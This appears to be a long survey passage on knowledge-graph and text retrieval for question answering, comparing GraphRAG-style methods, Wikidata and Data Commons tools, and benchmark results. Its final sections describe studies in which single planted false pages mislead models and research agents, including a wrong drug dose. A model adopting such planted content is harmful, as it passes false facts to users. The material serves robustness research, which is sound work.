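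CCoR is a compromise in which the model chooses only the relations, such as "winner" and then "worked with", and a query follows them for all the entities at once. Another question was which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" the basketball player Nate Robinson had played for. CCoR found eight teams, kept the one with that song, and answered "Washington Huskies football" after 6 model calls. Think-on-Graph made 32 calls and Plan-on-Graph made 30, and both answered "University of Washington".

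The third design uses fixed code for the lookup, like the direct lookup in the last section. Google's *Knowing When to Ask* (2024) describes a larger version for Data Commons, the company's collection of public statistics. A language model writes a request in ordinary English. Code then splits the request into a statistic, a place and attributes such as "ranking", and fits these into a template such as "How many XX in YY".

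| Design | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the query | Varied questions, counts and comparisons | Wrong items or relations in a valid query |
| Model walks the graph | Exploring when the path is unclear | Many model calls, and discarded entities |
| Fixed code | Common questions with a regular form | Anything outside the templates |

*Walk&Retrieve* (Böckling, Paulheim and Iana) prepares text from the graph before any question is asked. A program follows paths through the graph and a model turns them into sentences, so each question needs only one model call. On CRAG, a varied set of factual questions, accuracy rose from 9.3% without the graph to 21.5% with it. The rate of wrong answers barely changed (24.0% and 23.0%), so the graph mostly replaced missing answers with right ones.

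### Public services for Wikidata and Data Commons

Anyone can now connect a model to either graph through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for linking models to outside tools. Wikidata's service, which opened in October 2025, gives access to about 119 million entries, according to heise online's *Wikidata, world's largest structured knowledge DB, offers MCP access*.

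Wikidata's *MCP* page lists six tools. Two search for items and relations, two fetch an item's statements, one shows how an item is classified, and one runs SPARQL queries. The page advises using the other tools to confirm the items and relations before running a query. Saadé (2025), who manages AI work at Wikimedia Deutschland, says the purpose is to reduce invented identifiers and wrong assumptions about Wikidata's structure.

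These tools have limits that could easily mislead users. The query tool returns at most ten rows by default. The page also links to a plugin that answers questions such as who the presidents of France are, described as "based on SPARQL = no hallucination". That description is too optimistic, because France has had more than twenty presidents. A query with the default limit would return only correct names, but the list would be incomplete.

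Google has offered Data Commons through MCP since September 2025. In February 2026 it added a free hosted version, so users no longer have to run the software themselves (Moscoe, 2026, *Access public data insights faster*). The hosted version covers only the public Data Commons site, so an organization with its own copy of Data Commons still has to run its own server.

Neither announcement gives an accuracy figure. The nearest measurements for Data Commons are from *Knowing When to Ask*, which tested two methods on 101 questions that the team wrote.

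In the first approach, the model wrote its answer as usual and added a request to Data Commons next to each statistic. Code then put the Data Commons figure beside the model's own. Data Commons returned nothing for about three quarters of the requests. The figures it did return were right about 58% of the time, compared with 5% for the smaller model's own figures and 17% for the larger model's. Most errors came from Data Commons returning a related statistic instead of the one requested, often because it lacked the right one.

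In the second method, the system fetched tables first and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the answer from them. About 99% of the statistics it copied were accurate, but only 24–29% of the questions got an answer with statistics from the tables. The model's conclusions were less reliable, with 72–76% correct. In one case it took a median age of 35 as a sign of many young professionals and families.

Today's services let a user's own, much newer model call the tools directly, so these percentages don't apply to them. The gaps in coverage probably matter more than the models' age, since a better model still can't fetch a statistic that isn't in the database.

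### Wrong entities, wrong relations and old facts

If a system matches a name to the wrong entity, the query usually runs without an error and returns an answer that is true of something else. The simplest check is to show the user the description of the matched item, such as "British charity". The system should also pass identifiers between steps instead of names. Justin Bieber was born in London, Ontario, and a program that passes on only the word "London" may give the United Kingdom as his country of birth.

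A wrong relation often shows as an empty result. Zhang and Tsuda blame what they call *type-blind grounding*, which means choosing a relation because its name sounds relevant without checking whether it applies to that kind of thing. Many graphs declare which types of item can have a relation. If $\delta(p)$ is the set of types declared for relation $p$, and $\tau(e)$ is the set of types of item $e$, their system shows the model a relation only if

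$$\delta(p) = \emptyset \quad \text{or} \quad \delta(p) \cap \tau(e) \neq \emptyset .$$

Zhang and Tsuda's system hides a relation only when its declared types clearly conflict with the item's types, and keeps relations that have no declared types. For Jack London's novel *The Call of the Wild*, this removed 12 of 24 relations, including ones meant for people or countries. On the Wikidata tests, the system beat the next-best one by 2.4 to 20.3 points of F1, a score that rewards finding all the right answers and penalises wrong ones. It also produced fewer empty results.

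The filter can't catch a relation that has the right type but the wrong meaning. Place of death (P20) applies to people just as place of birth does. If a model uses P20 to look up where Curie was born, the query returns a place in France with no sign of an error. Someone has to compare the relation's label with the question.

Without its date, an outdated fact looks the same as a current one, and a current fact can be mistaken for the answer to a historical question. Of the two Wikidata tools that fetch statements, the quick one leaves out dates, other qualifiers and references, while the detailed one includes them. A system that relies on the quick tool can't check a fact's date or cite the publication that supports it.

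### When facts are missing

Every knowledge graph has gaps, but the usual benchmarks don't test their effect because they include only questions that the graph can answer. In *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) deliberately created gaps in Freebase, a large graph that is no longer maintained, and tested three systems on it. Think-on-Graph follows links through the graph step by step. In RoG, the model plans a chain of relations and a program fetches the matching paths. G-Retriever gives the model a small connected piece of the graph.

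In one test, they removed 5%, 10% or 20% of triples at random. In another, they found the shortest paths between the entity in each question and its answer, picked one path, and removed one triple from it. These are the accuracies on WebQSP, a set of real questions that people typed into a search engine:

| System | Full graph | 20% of triples removed | One path broken | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
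| RoG | 76.8% | 72.2% | 65.4% | 50.5% |
| Think-on-Graph | 44.2% | 41.6% | 38.3% | 34.6% |
| G-Retriever | 53.4% | 50.9% | 49.4% | 29.7% |

The small losses in the third column are weak evidence of robustness, because random deletion leaves any particular triple in place four times out of five. The full graph adds about 26 points to RoG's accuracy, and removing a fifth of the triples lowered it by 4.6 points, a little under a fifth of that gain. RoG would lose roughly that much if it failed whenever the triple it needed was gone.

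Breaking a single path hurt performance more, even though many questions have other paths to the answer. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the systems depend on particular paths. They also concede that some of the deleted facts can't be worked out from what remains, so no system could be expected to recover them.

One of their examples is the question "Which country was Justin Bieber born in?" They deleted the triple (Justin Bieber, nationality, Canada). The graph still contained his birthplace, London, and the fact that London is in Canada, but G-Retriever answered "Ontario" and RoG answered "London". The benchmark is also part of the problem here, because it uses nationality to answer a question about country of birth. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw but became a French citizen, so the same method could give France as her country of birth.

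The accuracy score checks only whether the right answer appears in the output, so a wrong answer like "Ontario" and "I don't know" both count as zero, though they are very different for a user. When a written query finds nothing, it returns no rows, and the program can report that the graph has no record. But a model given a few nearby triples can always output an answer drawn from them.

A graph that covers the wrong material can make answers less accurate. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Pilot Empirical Study on When and How to Use Knowledge Graphs*, tested Qwen1.5-7B, a small model, on a Chinese pharmacy exam. It scored 60.1% alone and between 63.7% and 74.6% with a specialised graph, depending on the method. With a medical graph that covered only part of the required material, five of the six methods scored below the model alone, the worst at 53.0%.

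### Answers from memory despite the graph

A system can fetch records and still answer from memory. In the question about Oscar winners, a walking system may collect a list of directors from the graph and leave the model to decide which are American. If the model mistakes Tom Hooper, who is British, for an American, his name stays in the answer because the system didn't check his nationality in the graph, which may well record it.

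Liu, Zhou and Wang's *Knowledge Grounded Rate* measures how often this happens. Each answer gets a weight according to where it came from, and the rate is the average weight. For ten questions it might look like this:

| Where the answer came from | Weight | Questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query results alone | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Query results, which the model then filtered from memory | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
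| The model's memory alone | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The rate is 6.5/10, or 65%.

With GPT-4.1 mini, the rates on WebQSP were 56.5% for Think-on-Graph, 63.3% for Plan-on-Graph and 90.4% for CCoR. On ComplexWebQuestions, a harder set whose questions often include extra conditions, they fell to 30.3%, 37.1% and 69.1%. Even CCoR, which Liu and colleagues designed with this problem in mind, falls back on memory when its search fails. That may be sensible for a quiz, but in a hospital it would be safer for the system to report that the graph had no answer.

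The rate is useful to log but easy to overinterpret. A query for Curie's place of death instead of her place of birth still gets the full weight of 1, because the answer came from the graph. A rate of 50% could mean that the model filtered every answer from memory, or that half the answers came straight from the graph and the rest didn't use it at all.

Liu and colleagues also multiply the rate by F1 to get a single score, *Faithful-F1*. If both are 50%, the score is 25% whether the grounded answers were the right ones or the wrong ones. Someone choosing a system would want to know which they were, so it is more informative to report accuracy separately for each row of the table.

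### How KG-Guard flags answers

The medical screen described earlier looks for a triple that matches a claim. This isn't enough for question answering, because an answer can be connected to the question by a true triple and still be wrong. Sydney is in Australia, but it isn't the capital. Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *KG-Guard*, trained a small neural network to judge whether an answer's place in the graph fits the question:

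1. The program takes the question, the part of the graph that the system retrieved, and the answers that the language model picked from it.
2. It marks the entities in the question and the proposed answers. It also adds a point for the question itself and links it to those entities.
3. The network passes information along the links, so that the numbers representing each answer come to reflect its neighbours, its relations and the question.
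4. A classifier turns these numbers into a probability that the answer is wrong, and the program flags the answer if the probability is high enough.

KG-Guard needs no access to the language model's internals and makes no extra model calls. But it doesn't directly test whether the graph supports an answer. In its training data, an answer is labeled a hallucination if it is missing from the benchmark's list of correct answers, so KG-Guard learns to predict errors from patterns in the graph.

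KG-Guard's F1 scores for spotting wrong answers were 82.0 on WebQSP, 87.4 on ComplexWebQuestions and 84.3 on PUGG, a set of questions in Polish. The last two are less impressive than they look, because more than 70% of the answers in those sets were wrong, so a program that flagged every answer would score 83.5 on both. KG-Guard's lead is much more convincing on WebQSP, where wrong and right answers were about equally common and flagging everything would score 65.9. GPT-5 mini, which Sawczyn and colleagues also tried as a checker, was usually right when it flagged an answer on WebQSP but missed more than half of the wrong ones.

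The flags also help correct answers. Sawczyn and colleagues sent the flagged names back to the language model with the same part of the graph and asked it to revise its answer, up to five times. The F1 of the answers rose by 13 to 14.5 points, mostly in the first round. Revision can't recover a fact that the system never retrieved, because the model receives the same triples each time. KG-Guard also needs labelled examples, and the researchers trained a separate version for each combination of model and retrieval method, so anyone who adopts it should expect to do the same.

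### How much the model could already answer

All three systems in the deletion tests answered many questions without the graph, so a system's overall accuracy is a poor measure of how much its graph contributes. Without a graph, RoG was about two thirds as accurate as it was with one, and Think-on-Graph was nearly four fifths as accurate.

Comparing different models can be badly misleading. *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with questions from March 2024. Qwen2-72B, whose training data end in June 2023, answered 16.2% of the sports questions from memory. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model with data up to mid-2024, answered 32.7%. On fast-changing sports facts, the scores were 3.8% and 27.4%. If someone had published a new graph method along with the newer model, much of this improvement could easily have been credited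 to the method.

Lin and colleagues built HybridRAG-Bench to reduce this problem. Their program collects recent research papers, extracts a graph from them, and has a language model write questions from paths in the graph and the text behind them. By choosing papers newer than a model's training data, they try to make sure that the model can't have memorised the answers. Because the graph is text-derived, the results apply only indirectly to a curated one. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-72B on questions from AI papers:

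| Type of question | Model alone | Neighbouring triples | Think-on-Graph | Text passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 21.2% | 34.0% | 53.1% | 53.6% |
| One fact with a condition | 20.3% | 23.9% | 35.1% | 67.6% |
| Several steps | 16.4% | 17.6% | 38.8% | 41.8% |
| Several steps, difficult | 17.7% | 14.9% | 39.6% | 29.3% |
| "What if" questions | 68.1% | 8.1% | 45.1% | 48.5% |
| Open-ended | 46.0% | 37.5% | 60.9% | 85.1% |

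The graph clearly helps with new facts. Think-on-Graph more than doubled the model's accuracy on questions about one fact and on both kinds of multi-step question. But it did worse than the model alone on "what if" questions, which depend more on reasoning than on lookup. Simply adding neighbouring triples worked very badly on these questions, because the model often responded that it didn't know.

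Averaging scores over all these question types can make a graph look almost useless. With DeepSeek V3.2, Plan-on-Graph scored 38.7% on the AI papers, compared with 37.8% for the model alone. On WebQSP, its published score with GPT-3.5 is about 19 points above the same model's score without a graph. Memorised WebQSP answers are unlikely to explain the larger gain, because they would also have raised the score of the model alone and so reduced the gain. More likely reasons for the smaller gain on the AI papers are the mixture of question types, the stronger base model, and a graph with more gaps. On a separate test, the program that built that graph captured only 71% of the facts in the source texts.

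The base model also has to be good enough to use the graph. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 models, scored 19.7% on the AI papers by itself and 8.3% with Think-on-Graph. With text passages it scored 41.8%, so it could use outside information when it didn't have to navigate a graph itself.

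## Choosing between text passages and a graph built from text

Few organizations have a curated graph of their own subject, so many systems described as graph retrieval build one from documents such as reports, contracts and emails. The alternative is to search passages of those documents directly. In the earlier test with invented clinical facts, the model was equally accurate with text and with an extracted graph, but the researchers gave it the right passage. The choice matters more when the system has to find the evidence itself, especially if the evidence is spread over several documents.

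### How a program builds the graph

The best-known design is Microsoft's GraphRAG, from 2024. It works roughly like this:

1. Split the documents into passages and have a language model list the triples in each. One passage might give (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) and another (Warsaw, capital of, Poland).
2. Merge entries for the same thing, so that "Marie Curie" and "Mme Curie" become one point in the graph and the two mentions of Warsaw join up.
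3. Divide the graph into *communities*, which are groups of closely linked entries.
4. Have a language model write a short report on each community.
5. When someone asks a question, retrieve the matching entries, triples or reports and put them in the model's input.

*Less is More* (2025) proves that a graph system that doesn't merge mentions of the same entity does no better than ordinary passage search. Without merging, two triples about Warsaw stay unconnected, so they are just two short pieces of text.

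Microsoft's system can search in two ways. *Local search* starts from entries that match the question and collects their neighbours and the reports on small communities. *Global search* uses only the reports on large communities. Another system, HippoRAG2, uses the graph to find passages and then gives the model the original text.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LinearRAG*, leave out the relations altogether. Their graph records only which entities each sentence and passage mentions. Let $M$ be a table with a 1 wherever a sentence mentions an entity, $\sigma$ the similarity of each sentence to the question, and $a_t$ the entities' scores after $t$ rounds of searching. Then

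$$a_t = \max\left(M^{\top}(\sigma \odot M a_{t-1}),\; a_{t-1}\right),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. If the question is which country Marie Curie's birthplace is in, only Curie has a score at the start. A sentence about her birth in Warsaw resembles the question, so it passes some of her score to Warsaw. In the next round, a sentence about Warsaw passes some to Poland. The system uses these scores to rank the passages.

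### How extraction goes wrong

Zhuang and colleagues show how extraction can turn the true sentence "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity" into the false triple (Einstein, won Nobel Prize for, theory of relativity). Nothing in the triple shows that a "not" is missing, so the model receives it as a fact. If the system cites the original document, a reader who opens it will find that it contradicts the answer.

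*Optimizing Hypergraph-Based RAG* (2026) describes how a graph built from text can lose expressions of doubt, and *A2RAG* (2026) describes how it can lose qualifiers. For example, a triple that links a drug to a disease may leave out that the source sentence was about children only.

Estimates of how often extraction produces faulty triples vary widely. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) found that 2.4% of 6,014 extracted triples were faulty, and some of those were just loose paraphrases. In *Dissecting GraphRAG* (Nishida, Munne and colleagues, 2026), 38.2% of the relations GPT-4o-mini extracted from medical abstracts matched human annotations, as did 10.8% of those from Wikipedia articles. Much of the difference probably comes from the second paper's scoring. Its annotators used a fixed list of relations while the model could make up its own, so a true triple could count as wrong.

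Omissions from a graph may be a bigger problem than errors in it. Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, built graphs for two sets of questions and found that only about 66% of the answers appeared in them as entities. A system that retrieves only triples can't find the rest. Graphs built from text also contain a lot of useless material. In *MemGraphRAG* (2026), deleting 40% of the triples, all from the rarest types, barely changed accuracy, which went from 64.85% to 65.28%.

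### Single facts and linked facts

Han and colleagues gave every method the same documents and the same answering model, Llama 3.1 8B. They first posted their comparison in February 2025 and published a revised version in August 2026. The first two columns below show F1 scores on Natural Questions, where most questions need one fact, and HotpotQA, where questions require linking facts. The other columns show accuracy on three types of question from MultiHop-RAG. For the unanswerable type, the correct response is that the documents don't contain enough information.

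| Method | Single facts | Linked facts | Comparisons | Questions about time | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 64.8 | 60.0 | 57.6% | 30.7% | 96.0% |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 98.7% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 60.6% | 50.6% | 80.1% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.0% | 53.3% | 19.3% |
| HippoRAG2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 58.4% | 49.9% | 85.7% |

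Text passages did best on questions about single facts, and the better graph methods were slightly ahead on questions about linked facts. The graph methods' large gains were on questions about time. Global search led the model to answer four out of five of the questions it should have declined (last column), which is the worst result for anyone concerned about fabrication.

The graph methods also gave the model more text. On MultiHop-RAG, local search supplied 9,770 tokens per question, compared with 3,631 for passage search. When Han and colleagues retrieved enough extra passages to match, using the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the overall score for passages rose from 65.8% to 71.0%, against 71.2% for the graph, so almost all of the graph's overall advantage had come from the extra text. The graph did contribute something on questions about time, where it scored 49.1% and passages scored 43.7%.

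A better extraction model can widen the gap again. With a graph built by GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, the 70B model scored 75.1%, but the 8B model did not improve.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, tested more varied tasks on old novels and on medical guidelines. These are the accuracy scores for three of their methods. The passage system included a reranker, which reorders the search results before the model sees them.

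| Documents and task | Passages | Microsoft's GraphRAG | HippoRAG2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels: single fact | 60.9% | 49.3% | 60.1% |
| Novels: linked facts | 42.9% | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| Novels: summary | 51.3% | 64.4% | 64.1% |
| Novels: creative writing | 38.3% | 39.1% | 48.3% |
| Guidelines: single fact | 64.7% | 38.6% | 66.3% |
| Guidelines: linked facts | 58.6% | 47.0% | 62.0% |
| Guidelines: summary | 65.8% | 41.9% | 63.1% |
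| Guidelines: creative writing | 60.6% | 53.1% | 68.1% |

HippoRAG2 scored about 10 points higher than passages on questions about linked facts in the novels, but only about 3 points higher in the guidelines. Microsoft's GraphRAG scored lower than passages on every task with the guidelines, so the choice of graph method can matter more than whether to use a graph. Xiang and colleagues generated the questions from relationships they extracted from the text, which may favour graph methods somewhat.

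*Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger advantage, an average of 27 points on questions about linked facts for the best of five graph methods. But its passage search covered all of Wikipedia, while its graphs covered only the text supplied with the questions. The graph methods had far less irrelevant material to sort through, which could explain much of the gap.

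With passages alone, splitting a question into parts and searching several times raised the score on HotpotQA from 19.0% to 38.2%, but lowered it from 21.0% to 13.3% on Musique, another set of linked questions. Repeated searching therefore isn't a dependable substitute for a graph.

### More evidence, but less of it relevant

Zhuang and colleagues examined what the systems retrieved from the medical guidelines. Graph methods such as LightRAG and HippoRAG (the predecessor of HippoRAG2) found somewhat more of the evidence needed for an answer than plain passage search did. But the text they retrieved was less relevant, scoring 36.9% to 54.6% for relevance, compared with 62.9% for plain passage search.

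Following links in a graph finds relevant evidence that doesn't resemble the question, but it also brings in material that is barely related. In Zhuang and colleagues' example, a question about the impacts of climate change retrieves passages on economic policy because a weak link connects the two. False triples add more misleading links, and the number of neighbours multiplies with every further step.

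The relevance score is also slightly biased against graphs. Xiang and colleagues, whose benchmark Zhuang and colleagues used, define it by the similarity between the question and the retrieved text. A passage about Warsaw and Poland that never mentions Curie may score badly on a question about her birthplace, even though the answer depends on it.

A graph can retrieve more of the evidence than text passages do without losing relevance. On linked facts in the novels, HippoRAG retrieved 87.9% of the evidence, compared with 64.5% for reranked passages, but its relevance was lower, at 58.8% compared with 82.1%. HippoRAG2 beat the passages on both measures, with 69.8% of the evidence and 85.8% relevance. Its prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, close to the 900 or so for passages, while Microsoft's GraphRAG used tens of thousands or more.

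### Which building step matters most

Nishida and colleagues changed one step of a GraphRAG system at a time. They used 1,500 medical abstracts about chemicals and the diseases they cause, and 4,051 Wikipedia articles. The score is the share of correct answers the system named, with no penalty for wrong ones.

| Version of the system | Medical abstracts | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Best version | 56.7% | 26.7% |
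| Triples extracted by a language model | 28.0% | 21.1% |
| Larger communities | 24.4% | 22.9% |
| Reports written by a language model | 33.5% | 26.5% |
| All three changes | 4.8% | 14.5% |

The best version used hand-annotated triples, so 56.7% is closer to an upper limit than to what a buyer should expect. The paper's tables link this score to the hand-annotated triples, although one passage attributes it to automatic extraction. Each community was one entity and its immediate neighbours. A template listed the facts in each community. In one comparison, the template produced all the medical reports in a fraction of a second, while a language model took 46 minutes. The model's reports read better but often left out facts or added false ones.

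Triple extraction and community size mattered most. Even with hand-made triples, the graph system did slightly worse than plain passages when it kept the usual large communities and model-written reports. The test favours graphs because Nishida and colleagues generated its questions from the hand-made triples.

### Nine set-ups on the same medical questions

*Is GraphRAG Needed?* (Chen, Razkenari and colleagues, 2026) compared an extracted graph with a curated one. The test, STaRK-Prime, has a document for each of about 129,000 drugs, diseases, genes and other entities, along with 8.1 million relations from PrimeKG. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the questions in all nine set-ups. In the last three, it acted as an *agent*, deciding what to search for and when to stop.

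| Set-up | Top answer correct |
|---|---|
| Documents | 61.5% |
| Documents with each entity's direct relations added at the end | 69.7% |
| Curated graph alone | 13.8% |
| Documents and a graph extracted from them | 56.0% |
| Documents and the curated graph | 64.2% |
| Documents, with fixed steps to rewrite the question and rerank results | 62.4% |
| Agent with those steps as tools | 65.1% |
| Agent with document search only | 68.8% |
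| Agent with document search and the curated graph | 60.6% |

Adding the extracted graph made the answers worse. One of the simplest set-ups did best, but it needs reliable relations to add to the documents, and here they came from a curated graph. Judging by the percentages, the test had about 109 questions, so the extracted graph's deficit is only six questions. Chen and colleagues used one dataset and one model, and the ranking of the set-ups could easily change with others.

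Retrieving more often didn't help because the model failed to use what it received. In one version with the curated graph, the system retrieved 83.5% of the correct entities, but the model named only 47.9%. The entities it missed tended to appear much later in its input than those it named. A model can therefore miss the answer in a long list of triples, even when all of them are true.

### Counting, listing and summarising

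Passage search is a poor way to count things. If someone asks how many of 400 contracts expire next year and the system retrieves ten passages, those passages probably cover ten contracts at most. *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes this problem for counting, ranking and finding the highest or lowest value. Further searches can find more contracts, but the results don't show whether any are still missing.

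Another remedy is to build a table instead of a graph of extracted triples. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (2025) describes a system that extracts the same fields from every document into a table and then queries the table. The system beat passage search on every dataset, and did best when the researchers supplied the right columns instead of leaving the system to infer them. This approach works well for fields such as expiry dates, but not for questions about information that has no column.

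Links that already exist in the documents can also help. Wedge, Stutter and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a graph of Wikipedia's titles, sections, paragraphs and links, without extracting any triples. Giving an agent tools to follow this graph could halve the number of hallucinated answers to complex questions, such as one asking for every battle of the first three Anglo-Dutch Wars and its victor.

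Microsoft designed GraphRAG's global search to summarise a whole collection, but the evidence that it does this better is weaker than it first seemed. The original tests used a language model to pick the better of two summaries. When Han and colleagues repeated this kind of test on one dataset, GPT-4o judged the local-search summary more comprehensive 97% of the time when it came first and 12% when it came second.

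They then averaged over both orders with GPT-5.4 as the judge. On two datasets, global search won 3% and 8% of comparisons on comprehensiveness, and 57% and 54% on diversity. Most of the questions were about particular people or events, so this wasn't a fair test of broad summaries. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) also found smaller gains for graph methods after correcting for biased judging and irrelevant questions. Global search is still worth trying for a question such as "What do these 5,000 complaints have in common?", but not for one that needs exact details.

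### Cost, updating and citations

Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to build graphs from documents, spending $13.19 per million tokens with Microsoft's GraphRAG and $2.85 with HippoRAG2. LinearRAG had no language model costs because it finds entities with a small program. Han and colleagues indexed a set of passages in 135 seconds, while building the GraphRAG version took 5,560 seconds.

Updates take little computation for passages and for LinearRAG, which processes only the new text. In a graph with communities, a new document can create links that change the communities, and the system then has to rewrite their reports. Deleting a document is also difficult unless the system records which passages each triple came from.

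Citations require the same record. A community report may combine twenty documents, and a reader who follows a citation to it finds only more machine-written text. Systems that return original passages avoid this problem.

A workload with mixed question types may justify using both passages and a graph. On MultiHop-RAG, Han and colleagues found that 13.6% of questions were answered correctly only with the graph and 11.6% only with passages. Giving the model both sets of evidence usually worked better than choosing one for each question, but it requires running both searches.

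| Type of question | What to try | Building cost | Updating | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | Passages with a reranker | Low | Index the changed passages | Easy: cite the passage |
| Several linked facts | Passages with repeated searches, then HippoRAG2 or LinearRAG if those miss links | Low for LinearRAG, moderate for HippoRAG2 | Process the changed passages and their links | Fairly easy: cite a passage for each step |
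| Counting or listing | A table of extracted fields, or a graph of existing links | Moderate for a table, low for existing links | Extract the changed documents again | Easy if each row or link points to its source |
| Summary of a whole collection | Community reports with global search | High | May require new communities and reports | Hard: trace each claim back to the original passages |

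## When the source is wrong or contradicts the model's memory

A system with retrieval depends less on its training text and more on what the search returns, which may be an outdated guideline, a joke or an advertisement. Knowledge graphs can also contain errors, and these are harder to spot because a wrong value in a triple looks exactly like a right one, without the visible signs that a bad web page often has.

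### Choosing between memory and the source

On any question, the model's memory may be right or wrong, and so may the source. A good system would handle the four combinations like this:

| | Source right | Source wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memory right | Answer and cite the source | Keep the remembered answer and mention that the source disagrees |
| Memory wrong | Take the source's answer | Look for another source, or decline to answer |

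The system can only compare the two answers, so it can't determine which combination applies. If they agree, they are probably right, although a popular myth may appear in both the training text and the retrieved page. If they disagree, either or both could be wrong.

The simplest policies are to always follow the source or to always trust memory. Suppose memory is right on 700 of 1,000 questions and the source on 900, and that the errors in one are unrelated to the errors in the other:

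| Which is right | Questions | Always follow the source | Always trust memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 630 | Right | Right |
| Source only | 270 | Right | Wrong |
| Memory only | 70 | Wrong | Right |
| Neither | 30 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Total right | | 900 | 700 |

A system that always chose correctly between the source and its memory would get 970 of the 1,000 questions right. Always following the source comes fairly close, but only because the source is so accurate. If the search returned pages that were right half the time, following them would give 500 right answers, trusting memory would still give 700, and always choosing correctly would give 850.

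In general, if memory is right with probability $m$ and the source with probability $s$, only the source is right on a share $s(1-m)$ of questions, and only memory is right on $m(1-s)$. Trusting the source therefore gives more correct answers when $s > m$, and both numbers vary a lot between subjects. In *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), GPT-4o without a source correctly answered 62.8% of questions about Olympic records but only 8.8% of those about recent news. Relying on a source that is right half the time would greatly improve its answers about news but make its answers about the records worse.

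### How readily models follow a false document

Wu and colleagues paired each of 1,294 questions with a page that answered it, then changed the answer on the page by different amounts. They multiplied doses and other numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, and replaced names with similar or ridiculous ones, such as Rob Greene or Blob Lawnface for Bob Green.

One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation in adults. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It switched to 30 mg when the page gave 30 mg and to 45 mg when the page gave 45 mg, but it still answered 20 mg when the page gave 300 mg. In general, the models were less likely to adopt absurd values than plausible ones. That is sensible, but readers are also least likely to notice a wrong dose when it is plausible.

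When the model's memory was right and the page was wrong, GPT-4o followed the page 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When the page was right and the model's memory was wrong, both followed the page about 90% of the time. A model can therefore get better at rejecting false pages without getting worse at accepting true ones.

Those models are long out of date. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested newer ones, though not the latest, on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question came with one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. In one version, the sentence came before the question. In another, the model answered from memory and then saw the sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed. Jeripity Venkata also ran a smaller test of 100 questions, warning the model that the document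 might contain errors and telling it to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | Sentence alone | After answering from memory | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

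The figures for the sentence alone probably overstate how easily the models are misled. Someone who states a fact and then asks about it may want the answer that follows from it. The models also often had no correct answer to abandon, since Claude answered only 52% of the questions correctly closed-book and GPT-5.5 answered 62%. But in a related test that reminded the models of their earlier answers, Claude adopted the false answer 93.2% of the time even when its own had been right.

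Telling a model to use its own knowledge is easy, but this experiment doesn't show that it works well in general. Every document was false, so a model that ignored documents altogether would have scored perfectly. A hospital system given the same instruction might ignore bad pages, but it might also ignore the hospital's own updated dosage guidelines.

Models were less likely to give up well-known facts. After answering from memory, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer for 94.6% of the least popular subjects and 71.0% of the most popular. This is roughly the right pattern, because memory is more reliable for popular subjects. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a 2026 keynote paper, reports that supplied text was least persuasive on facts that change over time or that people dispute. That pattern is less helpful, because an up-to-date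 source matters most for facts that change.

Ordinary search results seem to do much less damage than these planted falsehoods. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) measured how often models answered a scientific question correctly from memory but got it wrong after retrieval. The rate was 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 3.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but some other models made this error frequently. An irrelevant page is presumably easier to ignore than one that states a wrong answer.

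A single plausible page that directly states a wrong answer can be enough to mislead a research agent, a system that searches repeatedly and writes up what it finds. *DRNOISE* (2026) added one such page without changing the truthful records or the search tool. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points in four models that had done well without the page. The agents could still have worked out the right answer from the records, but often didn't once they had an easy answer.

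### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

*The SMeL Test* measures whether models, like people, judge a page partly by who published it. It uses documents that GPT-4o wrote about invented agencies, crimes and disasters. Each document imitates a source such as Encyclopaedia Britannica, Reddit or a fan fiction site, and has a matching web address. In one pair, the encyclopedia article gives an institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in a story remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion.

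The prompts told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. These are the failure rates when the untrustworthy source was fan fiction:

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only the story has the answer | 99.8% | 71.3% | 99.8% |
| Answer correctly when Britannica contradicts the story | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
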